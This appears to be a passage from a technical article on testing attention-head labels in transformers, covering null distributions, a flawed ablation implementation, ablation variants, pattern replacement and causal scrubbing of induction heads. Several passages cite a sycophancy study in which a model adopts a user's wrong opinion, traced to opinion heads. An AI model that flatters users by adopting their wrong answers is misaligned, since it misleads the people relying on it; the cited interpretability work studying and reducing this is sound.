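A null distribution is the range of scores a head would get if it did not do what the label claims. The sycophancy paper gives a single null value of zero for each score. For prefix matching this is slightly too low, since a head that spreads its attention evenly over two copies of 50 tokens scores about 0.014. A single value also doesn't show how much scores vary by chance.

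Researchers can build the distribution by keeping the second copy of the block, replacing the first with unrelated random tokens, and measuring attention to the same positions over many such sequences. An induction head's score might fall from 0.42 to 0.01, because the head no longer has anything to match. A head that attends a certain distance back regardless of content would keep its score. An untrained model can't provide this check, because its heads haven't learned to prefer particular distances.

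Testing more heads requires a stricter test for each one. If each of 1,024 heads has a 1% chance of passing by accident, about ten will. To keep the expected number of accidental passes below 0.05, each head's chance of passing by accident must be no more than about 0.00005, which takes more than 20,000 random sequences to establish. With 1,000 sequences, about one head would still pass by accident even if each head had to beat all of them.

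A head label needs a cut-off based on the size of the score, as well as a comparison with a null distribution. With enough sequences, a head that scores 0.02 can clearly exceed a null of 0.01, but that score is too low to call it an induction head.

The null distribution also has to match the claim. Yamagiwa and colleagues measure how much the directions one head writes to overlap with those another head reads from, on a scale from 0 to 64 in GPT-2 small, and compare the results with overlaps between random subspaces. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of the model's 768-dimensional residual stream have an average overlap of 64² / 768 = 5.3, and the overlap rarely differs from this by more than 0.3. An overlap of 8 is therefore far above chance, although it looks small out of 64. It still wouldn't show that the two heads work together, since trained heads may share prominent directions for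 many other reasons.

### An ablation that removed the wrong thing

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested how easily an ablation can go wrong in GPT-2 small. Each attention block in this model joins the outputs of its 12 heads, 64 numbers each, into a vector of 768 numbers, multiplies it by an output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. To ablate a head, a program should set that head's 64 numbers to zero before the multiplication.

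Huang found existing code that instead set 64 numbers to zero after the multiplication. By then, the matrix has mixed the heads' outputs together. The vector still has 768 numbers, so the software gives no error message.

Suppose a block has two heads and a two-number residual stream. Head 0 writes (2, 2) and head 1 writes (1, −1), so the block's output is (3, 1). Correctly ablating head 0 leaves (1, −1). Setting the first number of the block's output to zero instead leaves (0, 1) and removes part of each head's output.

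Huang compared the two ablation methods on a copying task. Each prompt listed four common words, then repeated the first three, and the model had to give the fourth. For each of the 144 heads, Huang measured how much each ablation lowered the log-probability of the correct word. The two sets of effects were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and no head was among the five with the largest effects under both methods. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001 and the top fives again did not overlap.

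The two methods differed by 0.067 nats per head on average. This is about a sixth of the effect of the most important heads, which was 0.412 nats, although Huang calls the two comparable. But it is more than twice the average effect of a randomly chosen head, so an error of this size could change the order of most heads in the ranking.

Short tests can catch this mistake. Huang's code checks that the ablation changes only the chosen head's numbers before the multiplication, and that removing the ablation restores the original output exactly. A test can also compute each head's output separately and confirm that the outputs, plus any constant the block adds, sum to the block's output.

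### What accuracy hides

GPT-2 small answered 99.5% of the copying prompts correctly but scored 0% on adding two numbers between 1 and 20. Accuracy on addition can't fall below 0%, so it can't show whether an ablation does harm.

Accuracy can also stay near its maximum while the model's confidence falls, because an answer changes only when another word becomes more probable than the correct one. In the copying task, the average log-probability of the correct word was −0.83 nats, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 44%.

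Huang therefore used log-probability to choose and test heads. On addition, it averaged −7.44 nats, equivalent to a probability of about 1 in 1,700, so it could still rise or fall measurably.

### Held-out tests and matched controls

Picking the five largest of 144 measured effects favours heads whose measurements happen to be too high. To avoid this, Huang selected heads on 100 copying prompts and measured their effects on another 100. The ranking barely changed between the two sets of prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.974.

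The selected heads were L0H0, L0H7, L0H10, L1H3 and L11H0. On the new prompts, ablating them one at a time lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 nats on average, which would reduce a probability of 44% to about 29%. Huang compared this with two kinds of control, each with 1,000 random sets of five heads:

| Heads ablated | Average effect (nats) | Middle 90% of control sets |
|---|---|---|
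| The selected five | 0.412 | |
| Random heads from the whole model | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Other heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

None of the 1,000 control sets had as large an effect as the selected heads, which gives p = 0.001, the smallest value possible with that many sets. The effect therefore recurs on new prompts and exceeds that of other heads in the same layers.

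It is less certain that this has anything to do with copying. Huang subtracted each head's effect on addition from its effect on copying. The average difference was 0.139 nats for the selected heads and 0.011 for random heads. This implies that ablating the selected heads also lowered the log-probability of correct sums by about 0.27 nats, two thirds of the effect on copying. About 8% of the random sets had at least as large a difference as the selected heads (p = 0.078).

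Huang then ran a larger test with 500 prompts per task, having decided in advance to report the result whatever it was. The difference fell to 0.056 nats, and about 27% of random sets equalled or exceeded it (p = 0.274). The selected heads again had larger effects on copying than either control, but little evidence remained that they matter specifically for copying. In DistilGPT2, however, the difference was 0.492 nats and no random set matched it.

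Addition is an awkward control task because GPT-2 small can't do it. A fall of 0.27 nats may not mean the same thing when the correct answer typically has a probability of 1 in 1,700 as when it has a probability of 44%. Ordinary text without repeats would be a better control, since the model predicts it reasonably well and it gives induction heads little to copy.

### Large effects from heads that don't perform induction

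Four of Huang's five heads are in the first two layers, and three of those are in the first, where induction is impossible. The list doesn't include L5H1, which Li and colleagues rank first on prefix matching in GPT-2 small, or L5H5 and L6H9, the induction heads in the name-predicting circuit.

Every later layer reads what the first layer writes, so damage there can affect almost any task, which would explain the poor specificity. Some early heads may also supply information that induction heads need. *Interpretability in the Wild* classifies L0H10 as a duplicate-token head, a type that position-based induction depends on, although the replication by Yamagiwa and colleagues did not reproduce this label. Huang ablated one head at a time, so redundancy may also have hidden the induction heads' effects.

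Unlike a prefix-matching score, an ablation ranking therefore identifies the heads that a task depends on, regardless of what those heads do. Anyone who called Huang's five heads "induction heads" because an induction task depends on them would be wrong about at least three.

Huang ranks claims from weakest to strongest: correlation, decodability (whether the information can be read from a head's output), an intervention effect, a specific causal contribution and a mechanistic role. Huang claims only an intervention effect for the five heads in GPT-2 small.

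### Zero, mean and resampled ablation

The value that replaces a head's output also affects the result. Suppose a later layer reads a single number from a head, and that number is 4 on half the inputs and 6 on the rest.

| Ablation | Number the later layer receives | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Removes the information and also the constant amount that the later layer may rely on |
| Mean | 5 | Removes only the information, but the model never normally produces a 5 |
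| Resampled (the head's output on another input) | 4 or 6 | Gives a normal value, but one that is wrong half the time |

Huang used only zero ablation and notes that some of the measured effect could come from the unnatural input this gives later layers. This is a particular concern for first-layer heads, because if they add roughly the same vector to every position, removing it could disrupt the whole model even though the vector carries no information about the text. Repeating the test with mean ablation would show how much of the 0.412 nats remains. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe mean ablation as only a partial solution. This fits the example, where the average is itself an unusual value.

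The average also depends on the texts used to compute it. Crosbie and Shutova used ordinary English. Averaging over prompts from the task instead would keep whatever the head does on every one of them, so the ablation would remove less.

Resampled ablation with a well-chosen second input can remove one specific kind of information. The sycophancy paper replaced heads' outputs on a prompt containing a user's wrong opinion with their outputs on the same question without the opinion, which removes only what depends on the opinion. Doing this for the four strongest opinion heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reduced the rate at which the model adopted the wrong answer from 100% to 13.5%. The paper used zero ablation for the more practical question of whether removing the heads entirely would reduce sycophancy without lowering accuracy too much.

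For an induction head, the matching comparison is a corrupted prompt that keeps the second copy of a repeated sequence but replaces the first with unrelated text, like those in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*.

Some researchers also freeze the attention patterns of all later heads while they ablate an earlier one. This makes the effects easier to interpret but excludes any effect the ablated head has by changing where later heads attend. A previous-token head contributes to induction in this way, by supplying the keys that an induction head matches. If the patterns are frozen, ablating the previous-token head could appear not to harm induction.

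### Replacing the attention pattern

An ablation can show that a head matters, but the head might matter for a reason that has nothing to do with its label. To test the label itself, a researcher can replace the head's attention pattern with the one the label predicts and see how much of the head's contribution survives:

loss recovered = (loss with ablation − loss with ideal pattern) / (loss with ablation − normal loss)

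Ablating a head might raise the loss from 2.00 to 2.20. If the ideal pattern gives a loss of 2.07, it recovers 0.13 / 0.20 = 65% of the increase.

Adam Scherlis used this method on two-layer models. The ideal pattern recovered 99% for the previous-token head but only about 65% for the induction head, or 75% with longer matches.

The method tests only where a head attends. It keeps the head's own OV circuit, so an anti-induction head could also recover nearly all of its effect with the ideal induction pattern. It also doesn't test how the head produces its pattern. Scherlis studied this in the weights and found that the previous-token head copies token information into a separate part of the residual stream, and the induction head's QK circuit translates it back to match it with the current token. He also found that the induction head's OV circuit copies tokens, with some blurring between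 tokens of similar meaning.

The measure is unreliable when ablation barely changes the loss, because it then divides by a number close to zero. If a head is redundant, it makes sense to ablate its substitutes first and then measure how much the ideal pattern recovers.

### Causal scrubbing

Researchers at Redwood Research developed causal scrubbing, which tests a complete hypothesis about the information a head uses. They keep the inputs that are relevant under the hypothesis and replace the others with values from an unrelated text. If the hypothesis is correct, the loss shouldn't change.

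Researchers used attention plots to identify two induction heads, L1H5 and L1H6, and a previous-token head, L0H0, in a model with two layers of eight heads and no MLP blocks. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) identifies heads with the same numbers in the same way, using a string that repeats the name "Dursley". The tokenizer splits this name into "D", "urs" and "ley", so an induction head at a later "urs" should attend to an earlier "ley".

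The researchers measured loss only after tokens where induction tends to predict the next token better than word-pair frequencies do. Replacing the outputs of both induction heads with their outputs on an unrelated text raised this loss from 0.160 to 0.213. They scored each hypothesis by the share of this increase that it avoided.

The textbook account makes three claims about an induction head. Its queries come only from the current token, its keys come only from the previous-token head, and its values come only from the attended token. The researchers tested each claim separately and then all of them together, and revised the account when it fell short:

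| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also keeps the full behaviour of four first-layer heads | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Replaces that last addition with a simple rule for three of them | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
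| Adds exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The textbook account recovers only 35%, even though two of its three claims look fairly good when tested alone. In every row, the combined figure is within two points of the product of the other three, which for the textbook account is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36. Small errors therefore compound, and three claims that each recovered 90% would probably recover only about 73% together.

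The 79% for keys is consistent with Scherlis's 99% for the previous-token head. He changed only that head's attention, so the other first-layer heads could still contribute to the keys, while the scrubbing experiment removed their contribution too. The two results may also come from different models.

Much of the remaining error came from three first-layer heads that attend to every copy of the current token, including the current one. They would probably get high duplicate-token scores. But in this model, a first-layer head's output depends only on which tokens it attends to, not on their positions, so attending to an earlier copy has the same effect as attending to the current token. When the researchers treated the three heads as if they always attended to the current token, the queries still recovered 97%. The duplicate-token label would correctly describe where these heads attend but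 would be misleading about what they contribute to induction. The duplicate-token heads in GPT-2 small are different because that model adds position information to the residual stream, and the heads can pass it on.

The previous-token head also had exceptions. In "I've", for example, it attended from "ve" to "I", skipping the apostrophe. It also behaved unusually after quotation marks, "a" and "an", and at full stops and "to". A previous-token score averages over all these cases.

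A hypothesis can recover a higher percentage while explaining less. Keeping the full behaviour of four heads recovered 91% but left unexplained what those heads do. Replacing that behaviour with a simple rule recovered only 86%, but the rule is a more specific claim. A hypothesis that everything is relevant would recover 100% and explain nothing, so the percentage is informative only alongside a description of what the researchers replaced.

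Causal scrubbing becomes harder in models with more layers, where each head has many more possible inputs, but tests of a single claim are still practical. One example is the copy-suppression-preserving ablation of L10H7. The sycophancy paper also tested a single claim, whether opinion heads carry the user's answer itself or only a reference to it, by moving heads' outputs from one trivia question to an unrelated one. If a head carried "Hydrogen", the probability of "Hydrogen" should rise in the new context too. The effect was only about a fifth as large for opinion heads as for the heads that retrieve the final answer, which suggests that opinion heads mostly carry a reference. The same test could distinguish induction heads that copy a token from those, such as L5H5 and L6H9, that mainly pass on position information.

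### A protocol for one head

Suppose head L14H3, in a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, looks like an induction head in a first scan. All the numbers below are invented. The steps are ordered roughly from least to most effort, and each uses different sequences from those in the first scan.

1. Fix the scoring method and check the target position. With a start token and two copies of 100 tokens, L14H3 gives 0.42 of its attention to the token after the earlier occurrence and 0.02 to the earlier occurrence itself. The opposite result would have ruled out induction and suggested a duplicate-token head.

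2. Replace the first copy with unrelated tokens. The score falls to 0.01 and never exceeds 0.04 in 25,000 sequences. If it had stayed near 0.42, the head would be attending by distance and not by matching tokens.

3. Measure the head's direct effect. It raises the attended token's logit by 0.9 relative to the average token, and by almost as much relative to other tokens in the same sequence. A clearly negative effect would have ruled out an induction head and pointed to suppression. An effect near zero would mean that any contribution passes through later layers.

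4. Score natural repeats in ordinary text. L14H3 gives 0.35 of its attention to the continuation, and 0.05 after a random token replaces the earlier match. A low score with the match in place would have limited the label to artificial sequences.

5. Test the ablation code, then ablate the head alone. The replacement outputs come from prompts with an unrelated first copy. The loss on repeated tokens rises by 0.02 nats, while ablating other heads in layer 14 changes it by between −0.02 and 0.05. This rules out a large individual effect, but redundancy could explain the result, so the label survives.

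6. Ablate the nine other heads that score highest on prefix matching, with and without L14H3. The loss rises by 1.1 nats without L14H3 in the group and by 1.5 with it. Adding a different head from layer 14 instead raises it to 1.2 at most. If L14H3 had made no more difference than those heads, there would be no evidence that the model uses it for copying.

7. Repeat step 6 on text without repeats. Adding L14H3 to the ablated group raises the loss by only 0.03 nats. A rise close to 0.4 would have suggested general damage, as with the heads that Huang selected in GPT-2 small.

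8. Keep the nine heads ablated and give L14H3 an ideal induction pattern. The increase in loss is now 1.2 nats instead of 1.5, so the pattern recovers 0.3 of the 0.4 nats that the head contributes, or 75%. A figure near zero would have ruled out the measured pattern as the source of the effect.

9. Scrub the head's keys, keeping only the information from previous-token heads. This recovers 0.12 of the 0.4 nats, or 30%. The result rules out the textbook mechanism as a sufficient explanation, because most of what the keys contribute comes from somewhere else.

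The same few runs produce the outputs of the first three steps for all 1,024 heads, while the last two steps need a separate hypothesis for each head. The failure at step 9 doesn't invalidate the earlier results, because the behavioural definition doesn't specify how a head finds the match. A researcher could accurately call L14H3 an induction head by behaviour and then revise the hypothesis about its keys, starting with longer matches and the other early heads.
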